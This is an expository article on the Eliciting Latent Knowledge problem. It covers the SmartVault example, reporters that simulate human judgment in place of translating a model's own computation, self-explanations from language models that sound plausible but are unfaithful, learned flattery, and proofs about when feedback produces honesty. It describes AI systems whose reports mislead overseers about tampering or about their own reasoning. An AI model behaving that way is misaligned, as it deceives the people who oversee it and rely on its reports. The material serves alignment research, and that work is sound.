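# Keeping Model Explanations Tied to the Model's Own Computation Instead of Simulated Human Judgment

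## Two ways to answer questions about what a model knows

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers, called activations, hold the information the network has computed about the input, but people cannot read them directly. One remedy is to train a model, either a second network or the same one, to describe the activations in words. But someone has to score these explanations during training, and if the scorer cannot read the activations either, the score measures how plausible an explanation sounds. A model can then score well by producing explanations a human would believe, whether or not they match what the network being explained computed.

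Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analyzed this difficulty in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety group. They asked how to train a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. Researchers call this problem ELK, after the title.

### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The building has a camera and many actuators, which are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's main component is a *predictor*, which takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will record if the building carries those actions out. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure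 then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

The search finds actions that produce good footage, but those actions may not keep the diamond safe. An action sequence that no human can follow may swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the theft. More cameras make this harder but don't rule it out. Even a guard who walks in and writes a report is effectively another sensor, because a capable enough system could disable the guard and write the report itself.

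Yet the missing fact is somewhere in the system. If the model correctly predicts that the screen will show a diamond after a robber has left with the real one, it must have computed that something happened to the camera. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but they give informal signs of it. One is that a feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the fact, and that this correlation improves the model's predictions.

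So they add a *reporter*, a further part of the network that receives the predictor's activations together with a question, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", and outputs an answer. An automatic procedure called gradient descent trains the reporter by making many small adjustments that lower its loss, a number that measures how far its answers fall short on a set of examples. People have to supply the answers to train on, and they can do so reliably only in easy cases. The developers might therefore let an AI run the vault for a while that is weak enough for a human to follow its every move and spot its occasional attempts at tampering. They would train the reporter on those cases and hope that it also answers honestly in the hard ones.

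### Direct translation and human simulation

To see how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows that show which nodes depend on which others, with probabilities for each node's value given the nodes it depends on. Once the observed nodes are fixed, probabilities can be calculated for all the others. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, infers everything else, and uses the result, *z*, to predict the second part of the video. The human has a different net, with nodes such as "where the diamond is". During labeling, the human sees both parts of the video and the actions, and infers the rest.

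A reporter could use *z* in either of two ways.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's nodes into human ones. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator searches the points for the diamond, sets the human node to the value that matches the diamond's coordinates, and uses that node to answer the question.

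The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then makes the inference a person would make from that footage about where the diamond is. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions to the problem, defines the human simulator as a map that translates the observations correctly and then fills in everything else by inference in the human's net.

The direct translator answers from *f*(*z*), where *f* maps the predictor's nodes *z* to the human nodes *h*. The human simulator answers from *q*(*h* | *v*₁, *a*, *v*₂), the probabilities a human would give to *h* after seeing the two parts of the video, *v*₁ and *v*₂, and the actions *a*. If *z* contains information about a doctored camera, the direct translator can always use it, but the human simulator's answer reflects the tampering only if it is visible in the footage or evident from actions that a person would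 understand.

| What happens | What the footage shows | Can humans label it correctly? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it out in front of the camera | A theft | Yes | No | No |
| A robber covers the lens with a photograph, edges showing, and takes it | Obvious tampering | Yes | No | No |
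| A robber tampers with the camera without visible trace and takes it | A diamond | No | No | Yes |

The training set contains situations like those in the first three rows. If every label is correct, the two reporters give the same answer to every example. The loss, *L* = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(answer, label), is an average over these examples, so it is equal for both reporters whichever error measure ℓ the developers pick, and another million easy examples would not change that. Which reporter gradient descent finds will depend on something other than the labels, such as which is simpler to build from the available parts. Developers can try to influence this with a *regularizer*, a term added to the loss that favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If training minimizes *L* + λ*R*, where λ sets the strength of the penalty *R*, the reporter with the lower *R* has the lower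 total when *L* is equal. It is not obvious what *R* should be, and better feedback on answers may not be enough without a regularizer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training feedback based on behavior alone is certain to produce an honest agent.

That was the case of perfect labels. Now suppose that people label 10,000 videos and that a good fake takes them in ten times. They write "yes" where the truth is "no". The direct translator answers "no" on those ten and pays for it in the loss, while the human simulator reproduces the mistake and pays nothing. The tie is gone, and it has gone the wrong way. (The mistake has to be one that a model of the labelers could foresee. A random slip of the hand costs both reporters the same.)

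People disagree about how much label errors matter. Christiano and colleagues cite the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as putting them near the centre of the problem, but set them aside in their own work because they see several ways to reduce or tolerate them. The loss could penalize an answer only when a human is confident that some alternative is better. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and developers could find and recheck the few labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter. Christiano and colleagues also think that if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. They note, however, that removing label errors can only bring the direct translator back to a tie with the human simulator.

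### Not a liar, and perhaps not really a simulator

A human simulator can give a false answer without trying to deceive its users. A lying model represents the true answer and outputs a different one to mislead. In the fourth row of the table, the human simulator infers from the footage that the diamond is in the room and reports that. The conflict is between the reporter and the predictor, which has inferred that the diamond is gone. A test for deceptive intent in the reporter could therefore find none, even while the system as a whole denied an event whose consequences it was correctly predicting.

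On another reading, even the word "simulator" misidentifies the problem. Suppose a model is trained without a predictor, only on questions with correct, human-supplied answers. Nothing in that training favors working out *what a human would answer* over working out *the answer*, and the first is, if anything, a more roundabout way of doing the second. Whichever the model learns, it will fail on questions much harder than humans can handle, because it never had occasion to acquire the ability. A predictor is meant to get past this limit. It is trained on sensor data, which no human has to understand first, so it can learn things that humans could not label. A reporter that reasons for itself from the footage loses that advantage. On this view, the fault is structural, because the reporter answers alone when it should use what the predictor has learned. Imitating human reasoning is just one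 way of answering alone, and a reporter that reasoned with inhuman concepts could fail in the same way.

This seems largely right, and it explains why changing the reporter's goal would do little to fix the problem. It also fits how Christiano and colleagues use the term "human simulator", which they apply even to reporters that reason far better than any actual person. But it leaves out that the loss does favor predicting people over finding the truth where the labels contain errors. It also leaves out that consulting the predictor is not enough unless the reporter reads the right part of it. A predictor that foresees human behavior must contain some model of humans, so a reporter could consult it and read off what the humans will believe.

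### When the predictor's concepts are not ours

The predictor is trained to produce accurate footage, and the concepts that work best for this may not be the ones people use. Christiano and colleagues call this difference an *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of things and properties someone uses to describe the world. If the predictor instead had one node for "the diamond is in the room", direct translation would mean copying that node's value, and it would be hard to see why training would produce anything else.

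They give a version of it that is precise enough to program, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead by fixed rules. Their predictor models every cell. The humans in the example see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, and they think in terms of objects, one of which has size 5 and travels diagonally. In this setting, the direct translator and the human simulator are both well defined, and they are plainly different programs. The direct translator needs a dictionary from object names to patterns of cells. To answer whether a certain object will be at a certain place and time, it adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories in which the matching pattern appears there. The human simulator reduces each history to the block counts and works out which objects a human would infer from them.

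In real systems, Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy cases, where the model's internal quantities don't match any concept a person would recognize, than about such tidy ones, where one party represents the world as atoms and the other as objects.

Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, have since found mild cases. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) describes one in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A person asked which month comes six months after August might count through the calendar, but the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It represents each number by its remainders, each a position on a circle, rather than as a point on a line. For example, 17 is a 1 on the circle for division by 2, a 2 on the circle for 5, and a 7 on the circle for 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026),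 a paper on the same finding, reports a check in which researchers moved activations from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem and the model output 14. Goodfire acknowledges that it had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to change the model's answers, so the account is incomplete. People did eventually decode this representation, but it appeared in a small model doing calendar arithmetic, where one might have expected human concepts to be good enough.

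### One imaginable failure is enough

Nobody has shown that a predictor would reason with a Bayes net, and Christiano and colleagues say that a real predictor would be messier. The assumption makes sense only as part of their method, a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which that training might go wrong, including how the predictor works there. The builder then states what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead. The builder may still object that the scenario is incoherent, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If neither objection holds up, the builder needs a new proposal.

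The SmartVault argument is one round of this game. The proposal was to train on easy questions, the test world was the one with two Bayes nets, and the bad reporter was the human simulator. The breaker must describe a clear failure, in which the model understands the question and has the information to do better, but gives an answer that is wrong under any reasonable reading of the words. The breaker does not have to show that the test world is likely.

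Christiano and colleagues set such strict rules because they fear that a method that works on systems with roughly human ability could fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. They also find this approach faster, since they can test many ideas on paper in the time one experiment takes.

A counterexample of this kind shows that a training method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it fails on any existing system or how likely it is to fail. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, and think it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would learn direct translation, because the predictor has already interpreted the scene. For a developer who had to act at once, they recommend training many reporters in different ways and distrusting any plan that even one of them flags, which is quite unlike a worst-case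 solution. Surviving the game doesn't guarantee that a proposal works either, since the breaker may have missed a counterexample. The list of conditions under which each proposal fails is still useful in practice, because experimenters can look for those conditions.

### Language models as their own reporters

A language model acts as the predictor when it computes an answer. If a user then asks how it got that answer, the same model writes the explanation, so it is also the reporter. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these roles as the "target model" and the "explainer model".

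*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It reports two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, Claude's explanation was the method taught in school, in which one adds the units and carries the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. If so, the explanation simulates what a person would write instead of reporting the model's own computation. This is a conjecture about training, however, and the tracing method captures only part of the model's computation, even on short inputs.

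Research on explainable AI calls an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model represents or computes. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) credits these terms to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, as when a model reaches a wrong answer by bad reasoning and describes that reasoning accurately. In the SmartVault example, the direct translator is meant to give faithful answers, while the human simulator gives plausible ones.

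The usual measures of plausibility can reward a model for simulating human judgment. Most studies either ask people to rate a model's explanations or compare them with explanations that people wrote (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*). A perfect simulator of people would get the highest score on the second measure by construction, and very likely on the first. High scores can also do harm, because people often find a model's explanation persuasive when its answer is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such explanations can be faithful at all, in part because a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to a record of how the answer came about. Their doubt rests on an argument about how such models work rather than on a measurement, and Li and colleagues found that a modest amount of extra training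 can teach a model to describe some of its internal features accurately.

The problem is mostly harder for language models than for the SmartVault. The SmartVault's predictor learns from camera footage, and it models human reasoning only as far as that helps it predict what the camera will show. The reporter could reuse that model or learn its own. A language model learns to continue human text, including explanations, so it already has a human simulator before anyone asks it to explain anything. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that as language models become harder to understand, it becomes unclear whether a model's words convey its own beliefs or predict what a human would say. A language model's explanations are also harder to check. Someone could in principle look in the vault for the diamond, but to learn whether a model really carried the 1 in an addition, researchers have to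 analyze its computation or find an indirect test. Natural language autoencoders provide one such test, scoring an explanation by how well a second model can rebuild the original activation from it.

Language models' explanations do carry information about how the model decides. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude work through a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found the intermediate steps it described in its activations. But when they asked for the cosine of a large number, they found no evidence of the calculation it described. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted another model's answers better when they could read its explanations. Explanations from the best explainers corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. However, an explanation can help with prediction and still misdescribe the computation. For example, someone who believes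 Claude's claim that it carries the 1 will correctly predict that it answers 95, even though Claude computes the sum another way.

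## What feedback on answers can and cannot guarantee

The direct translator and the human simulator fit the training data equally well because every label comes from a person who watched the footage and understood it. Adding situations that would fool a person watching, with labels from some other source, could favor the direct translator over the human simulator, which would get those examples wrong. Christiano and colleagues tried three ways to obtain such labels, and in each case found a bad reporter that still fits them.

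### Three sources of better labels

In the first approach, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then writes the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The watcher thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that imitates the watcher therefore gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

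But the watcher only lacked an idea that any person could have had. A better simulator can check all hundred vulnerabilities. In terms of Bayes nets, it still uses the human's net, but does inference in it better than any human would. Its inference can't be perfect, since recovering a text the operator has encrypted, for example, could take impossibly long, but it doesn't have to be. If the predictor foresaw that the footage would look normal, it must have worked out what the operator did to the camera, and a reporter of similar ability can work that out too. If the predictor missed the trick, the direct translator is wrong as well. The two reporters therefore do equally well again, and they differ only when the vault's AI uses something that no human concept covers, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts memory under conditions that look harmless to people.

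The second attempt therefore uses AI assistants to teach people new concepts. The assistants help them run experiments and consider hypotheses until an operator can deliberately exploit the transistor effect and label the result correctly. Nobody knows how to train such assistants safely, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that it can be done.

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample depends on how much computation training takes. Gradient descent keeps whatever improves the predictor's forecasts, even if no one can understand it. A network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. They want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the AI without it, and with so little extra, assisted human science may not discover everything the predictor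 has learned. A reporter that uses the best concepts people have by then will match every label but leave out anything the predictor has learned that those concepts don't cover.

This counterexample is less secure than the previous one. Christiano and colleagues allow that someone might show that assisted humans can learn anything gradient descent can. In *ELK prize results*, a review of the 197 proposals it received, the Alignment Research Center also concedes that a simulator of such well-informed people might be too slow or complex for training to find, or might be right about everything. It knows of no argument that establishes either.

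In the third attempt, imitative generalization, people adopt what gradient descent has found. The technique searches through possible changes to the human's Bayes net. For each change, a model estimates what a person who adopted it would predict, and the search keeps the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. The hope is that the search adds concepts such as transistors to the net and leaves the "diamond" and "robber" nodes unchanged. But the net that predicts best may lack those nodes, or it may keep their names and change what they stand for, which is worse if nobody notices. A person who adopted such a net could predict footage very well and still be unable to label whether the diamond was there, because the ontology mismatch would now be between their new net and their old concepts.

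Christiano and colleagues still see some hope. If someone gave us the code of a simulation containing our own world, we might find ourselves in it much faster than we could have written it, and immediately know that we had matched the right parts. But they cannot yet describe how people would recognize a correct match for an arbitrary neural network, and without that the original problem remains unsolved.

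### Observing, believing and answering

Friedl and colleagues replaced the game of builder and breaker with definitions and proofs. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added decision nodes for an agent's choices and utility nodes for its reward. Chance nodes still stand for facts about the world. An arrow from a chance node to a decision node means the agent knows that fact when it chooses.

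In their simplest example, an AI receives a question *Q* about the weather and three measurements, *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃, for temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and gives an answer *D*. Sunshine, *Y*, affects the measurements, so arrows run from *Y* to them, but no instrument records it. There is no arrow from *Y* to *D* because the AI does not observe sunshine, and none from *Y* to the reward *U* because the developers do not observe it either. The developers can give a reward of 1 for a correct answer about temperature and 0 for a wrong one, but they cannot check answers about sunshine.

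A variable is *observable* for an agent that has direct access to it when making a decision, and *latent* otherwise. Neptune was latent for astronomers who inferred it from the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle when he found it with a telescope in 1846. In eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the variables that matter are latent for the person asking. The AI may have access to more data than that person, or it may understand the same data better, as when a drone streams laser measurements that its owner can't interpret.

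An answer *D* = *y* is *truthful* if *Y* really equals *y*. It is *honest* if *y* is the agent's own best guess, that is, if for every other possible value *y*′

Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *y*′ | observations),

where Pr_A stands for the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world. Honest answers can be false. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will sometimes repeat a mistaken call in good faith. Another referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call, and that is honest too.

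### When correct feedback produces honest answers

Developers usually can't read an agent's probabilities, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers when they know the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful policies are the same if the agent is capable enough and its observations leave only one answer possible in the real world.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. Suppose an agent loses less than δ in expected reward, compared with the best possible, under every change to its environment. For example, if its wind gauge jams at "no wind" and its reward depends on the actual wind, a capable agent stops relying on the gauge and infers the wind from the other measurements. Then the probabilities in the agent's model differ from the true ones by at most *C*δ, where *C* is a constant. If the true answer has a real probability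 of 1, the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − *C*δ. When *C*δ is below one half, the agent gives the true answer more than half the probability, so its best guess is correct.

This holds for almost all environments with one decision and one reward, under two conditions. First, the best policy must differ between some environments, since otherwise the agent could do well without a model of the world. Second, the agent's answer must not change anything else that its reward depends on. A system whose answers determine what the vault does next could violate the second condition.

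Rewarding truth encourages honesty even when the observations leave some doubt, because an agent maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer it thinks most likely. If an infallible video review graded every call, the first referee would do best to keep trusting the linesmen.

### The impossibility result

Real graders are fallible, so Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator, *E*, who forms a best guess from the available evidence and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's answer matches it. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an *evaluation simulator*, their more general name for the human simulator. In their example, the agent judges whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer grades its judgments.

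The first case is an evaluator who makes mistakes during training. A mistake is *learnable* if the agent's best guess about what the evaluator will think differs from its best guess about the truth. If training includes learnable mistakes, every agent that earns the maximum reward is dishonest. Suppose the evaluator is an engineer who overlooks a certain kind of bug 40% of the time, at random. An agent that detects the bug still predicts that the engineer will call the code faulty, so the honest answer earns more reward on average. If the engineer overlooks the bug 60% of the time, calling the faulty code correct earns more.

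The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer correctly judges all 1,000 ordinary programs in the training set. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator both score 1,000. After training, both agents judge 100 programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest agent calls all of them faulty, while the simulator calls all of them correct, as the engineer would. The honest agent gets 100 and the simulator 0 if answers are scored by the truth, and the results are reversed if they are scored by agreement with the engineer.

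Telling the truth and matching the engineer are therefore different goals that require the same behavior throughout training. An agent that matches the engineer optimally everywhere also tells the truth optimally during training, so a training method that might output any agent with a perfect score might output this one.

Adding some of the subtle programs to the training set does not solve the problem. If the engineer labels them, the labels contain mistakes that the model can learn. If the person who planted the bugs labels them, a model that simulates the engineer loses points, but one that simulates the bug-planter gets a perfect score, as a better simulator did when the vault's operator wrote the labels.

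### Which assumptions a training method could escape

The theorem applies only to training methods that are *indifferent* between agents with a perfect score, meaning that, for all the developers know, the method may output any of them. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's summary, which covers every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior. Even when the reward depends only on behavior, gradient descent favors some solutions over others because of the network's design and starting weights. It may well favor honest agents. But indifference is defined by what the developers know, so they have no guarantee if they don't know which solutions gradient descent favors.

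The conclusion follows almost immediately once indifference is assumed. The proof also shows that the evaluation simulator is among the agents with a perfect score, but it doesn't give the probability of getting a simulator. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of getting an honest agent, so it allows for a method that produces one 999 times in 1,000.

Indifference is also the most promising assumption to relax. Doing so requires a method that favors one of two agents that earn equal reward, so raising the required score doesn't help. A regularizer might help, as might feedback that uses interpretability methods to examine the agent's internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest such feedback as future work but offer no solution.

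Another assumption is that the evaluator errs somewhere outside training. This would not hold if developers had correct labels for every kind of situation the agent will face. Better instruments can make some latent variables observable, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that they will ever reveal every fact of interest. Developers can know the correct answers in a simulated world, so some entrants for the ELK prizes proposed training reporters in simulations. The Alignment Research Center replied that sufficiently realistic simulations would be very hard to build, and that a reporter might translate directly in the simulation but not in the real world.

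Honesty is not guaranteed even with the remaining assumptions, and dropping them would not help because they mostly make the problem easier than it really is. Under these assumptions, the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch, and every question clearly refers to one of those variables. The agent is never wrong about what it observes, and the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world.

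Economists know how to make people reveal private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. But such mechanisms take the bidder's goals as fixed, whereas training shapes the agent's goals. They also depend on the auctioneer handing over the object each time, while a reporter has to stay honest in use, when nobody is rewarding its answers.

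### From more careful judges to the truth

Even if no available judge is good enough, a model might still learn to answer correctly from a series of improving judges, and several entrants for the ELK prizes proposed something like this. Let *H*(1) be the judgment of a person in a hurry, *H*(2) that of someone with more time, and so on, with *H*(*n*) approaching the correct answer as *n* grows. Developers would train the model on *H*(1) to *H*(*N*) and hope it generalizes to the truth, or at least to *H*(*n*) for some *n* far larger than *N*.

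The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a model that learns to simulate *H*(*M*), a judge better than any in the training data (*M* > *N*). Good enough tampering might still fool this judge. If simulating *H*(*M*) is simpler and faster than translating directly, nothing in training favors the translator.

Developers could instead tag each label with its judge's number, and arrange the data so that a model has to reproduce the early judges' mistakes to do well. A single *H*(*M*) would then score badly, and the model would have to learn how judgments change with *n*. At deployment, the developers would enter a very large number. But the simplest way to fit such data is probably to model the process that produced them, which never included a judge number one billion. The model might treat the number as a typing error or some other accident, and answer accordingly.

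*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) tested a related method that describes the judge in words. Each training prompt describes whoever will evaluate the answer, including their flaws. When the model is used, the prompt describes a better evaluator that never appeared in training. Words have an advantage over a serial number because a language model can already predict, to some extent, what an unbiased evaluator would want.

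Their first experiment tested political bias. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on articles written for four kinds of evaluator: strong progressive, moderate progressive, moderate conservative and strong conservative. The articles argued well for the side the evaluator favored and badly for the other. They then gave the model 1,350 new pairs of prompts, each pair taking opposite sides of an issue, with a label describing an unbiased evaluator. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the responses even-handed in 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The gain therefore did not come from the extra text in the prompt. Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0%, though it refused requests more often, so the labels undid a little under half of the drop caused by the biased data.

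The second experiment concerned flattery. Qwen2.5 7B saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether it was right. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for approving it, where *s* measured how suggestible the evaluator was. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which the prompt displayed as a suggestibility of 33% to 100%. The researchers then tested the model with a displayed suggestibility of 0%.

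| Training | False-positive rate (approving wrong answers) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages combine two different outcomes. In six of the nine training runs with correct labels, the model learned to follow the label closely, and in the other three it stayed about as flattering as the original model.

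These results show that a model can respond sensibly to a description of an evaluator it never met in training. They don't answer the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, because neither experiment required the model to go beyond every judge in the training data in the relevant way. "Unbiased" lies between the progressive and conservative evaluators, so the first experiment is closer to interpolation. In the second, rejecting a wrong answer earned more points than approving it whenever *s* was below 1, which was half of the training range. The model had therefore already learned from evaluators who rewarded the truth, and the 0% label required the same behavior. The comparison also favored the model with usable labels. Averaged over the training range, approving a wrong answer earned 1 point, the same as rejecting it, so a model without a usable label had no incentive to stop flattering.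 And since anyone can check a one-digit sum, a slightly better judge and a perfect one would give the same answers.

Harris and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept. They discuss the main worry, which is that a model might take a label as a clue to which real evaluator produced it, and discount a description that fits no real evaluator. They expect the model to give the description some weight anyway, but are uncertain. They also argue that describing one's feedback accurately is easier than giving accurate feedback. That seems right for known biases, but it helps less with tampering that nobody has noticed, because people can't describe problems they don't know about.

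### Many readings of one network

Even a reporter that does consult the predictor can attach the wrong meanings to the teacher's words. In logic, an interpretation assigns the words in a set of sentences to the things they refer to. Here the sentences are the teacher's answers, and an interpretation might assign "diamond" to one pattern of activations in the predictor and "robber" to another. Training looks for an interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true. There can be a great many of these, and only one or a few assign the words to the activations the predictor actually uses to represent diamonds and robbers.

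Suppose that in every training video the alarm is silent exactly when the diamond is in the room. A reporter could then attach the words "the diamond is in the room" to the predictor's node for a silent alarm and get every label right. It would give the wrong answer when a thief disabled the alarm and took the diamond. More varied videos would expose this mistake, but more questions might not. If an interpretation makes a set of sentences true, it also makes true everything that follows from them, so questions whose answers follow from earlier answers test nothing new. The larger the network is relative to the set of labels, the more such coincidences are possible.

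In the extreme case, a reporter predicts what the teacher would say and then constructs an interpretation of the predictor's activations that makes those answers true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. So it isn't enough for a reporter's answers to be true of the activations under some interpretation, because a reporter could meet that requirement and be no more informative than a human simulator.

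The theorem has limited bearing on actual training. A logician applying it can choose what the sentences are about, whereas a reporter has to work with one particular network. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a simple interpretation, and a reporter of limited size can't store an arbitrary dictionary. The objection shows that correct answers don't single out the right dictionary, but not that gradient descent will find a wrong one.

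One response is to ask interpretability experts what a given part of the predictor represents, instead of asking people whether the diamond is in the room, and to train the reporter on the experts' answers. This would also help when the predictor is mistaken. If it wrongly infers that the diamond is safe, training on correct labels about the vault would penalize the reporter for translating that belief faithfully, while training on correct labels about the network would reward it. But the experts are evaluators too, and a reporter trained on their answers will copy any consistent mistakes they make in reading the network.

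Christiano and colleagues also concluded that developers seem to need information beyond a reporter's behavior. The human simulator and the direct translator can give the same answers but compute them differently. If these differences show up in a reporter's size, its running time or the activations it reads, a training penalty could use them. Comparing the reporter's answers across related inputs might reveal other differences.

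## Penalties on the size, computation and inputs of the explaining model

The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues depends on training favoring neither the direct translator nor the human simulator. A penalty on a reporter's size, running time or inputs makes training favor one of them, but this helps only if the direct translator incurs the smaller penalty.

Training with a penalty minimizes *J* = *L* + λ*R*, the answer loss plus the weighted penalty. Between the translator (T) and the simulator (S), the difference is

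*J*(T) − *J*(S) = [*L*(T) − *L*(S)] + λ[*R*(T) − *R*(S)].

If every label is correct, the first bracket is zero and the winner is the same for every positive λ. Otherwise λ must be large enough to outweigh the advantage the simulator gets from copying labeling mistakes. If λ is too large, a reporter that says "yes" to every question beats both, because it is very small and needs almost no computation.

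Christiano and colleagues give pseudocode for several penalties, with λ set to 0.1 as an example. Their *R* depends on the question, the predictor's activations and the reporter's own parameters, so it can respond to how an answer came about. (Developers can also penalize the length of a written explanation, or inconsistencies between answers, but those penalties apply to what the reporter outputs.)

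### Size

A human simulator must contain a person's whole model of the world, a procedure for reasoning with it and a way to get the footage out of the predictor. A direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's activations. It doesn't need to store how the concepts relate to one another, because the predictor has already computed what happened. One would therefore expect the translator to be smaller.

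The pseudocode measures size as *R* = ‖θ‖², the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters θ. Christiano and colleagues doubt this is the best measure, but they expect their counterexample to work against any other. Developers could increase the translator's advantage over the simulator by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A translator needs very few definitions for that question, while a simulator still needs most of the human's model. Once developers trusted the narrow reporter, they could require a general one to agree with it on that question.

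The counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are very far from human ones. Suppose people think in terms of solid objects, and the predictor's model has further layers beneath those objects, first molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each added layer may lengthen the definition of "a person in the room" in the predictor's terms, while the human's model stays the same size.

Suppose, for illustration, that simulation takes 1,000,000 bits regardless of the predictor, and that translation takes 10,000 bits for each layer of abstraction between the human's concepts and the predictor's. At 20 layers, the translator takes only 200,000 bits, so the penalty favors it. The two tie at 100 layers, and beyond that the penalty favors the simulator. A larger λ doesn't change this threshold, because it multiplies both bit counts. If translating for one narrow question takes only 1,000 bits per layer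 and simulation still takes 1,000,000, the threshold rises to 1,000 layers, but the penalty still favors the simulator beyond it.

Christiano and colleagues make the same argument more precisely in their Game of Life example. The length of the translator's dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells in each object's pattern. They expect the simulator's rules for how objects move, collide and decay to grow more slowly. The dictionary estimate assumes that a pattern has no description much shorter than a full list of its cells. Objects built from repeated parts would have such a description, so the translator would remain smaller than the simulator up to larger pattern sizes.

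### Running time

Simulation also seems slow, because answering even one question requires inference from the whole video, whereas the translator looks up what the predictor has already inferred. So developers could set *R* to the time the reporter takes to answer. The pseudocode measures this time with a clock, but in practice developers would calculate it from the network's design and the input, so that gradient descent can use it.

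A penalty on computation seems at first to fail in the same way as the size penalty. If the predictor's Bayes net has 10 trillion nodes, the reporter may have to look at a great many of them to find the answer, and even a quick operation takes a lot of computation when repeated that often. In the Game of Life, the translator has to compare every cell of a pattern with the predicted grid, while the simulator works with coarse counts.

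But the simulator's running time is not fixed, because its inference can only be approximate and it gets more answers right the longer it runs. The translator reuses inference the predictor has already done. As developers make the predictor larger, it does more inference that the translator can reuse, and a simulator would need more time to match that inference. The translator's advantage could therefore grow along with its penalty.

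This decides the outcome only if the training questions are hard enough. If a simulator can answer all of them with a moderate amount of inference, more inference doesn't help it, so the computation it needs is again fixed, and translation is slower than simulation when the predictor is large enough. Questions that are too hard even for the predictor, such as the contents of an encrypted message, don't help either, because the translator also gets them wrong. Developers need questions that the predictor has already answered while making its forecast, but that are slow to answer from the footage using a person's concepts. Translation also has to save the simulator more time per added parameter than any other shortcut, because otherwise training will find the other shortcut first.

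Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone will construct such a dataset, and they were more hopeful about this approach than about those they had examined earlier. They also argue that answering honestly need not be the best strategy in every case, as long as the best reporter contains a direct translator somewhere inside it, because developers might then be able to extract it.

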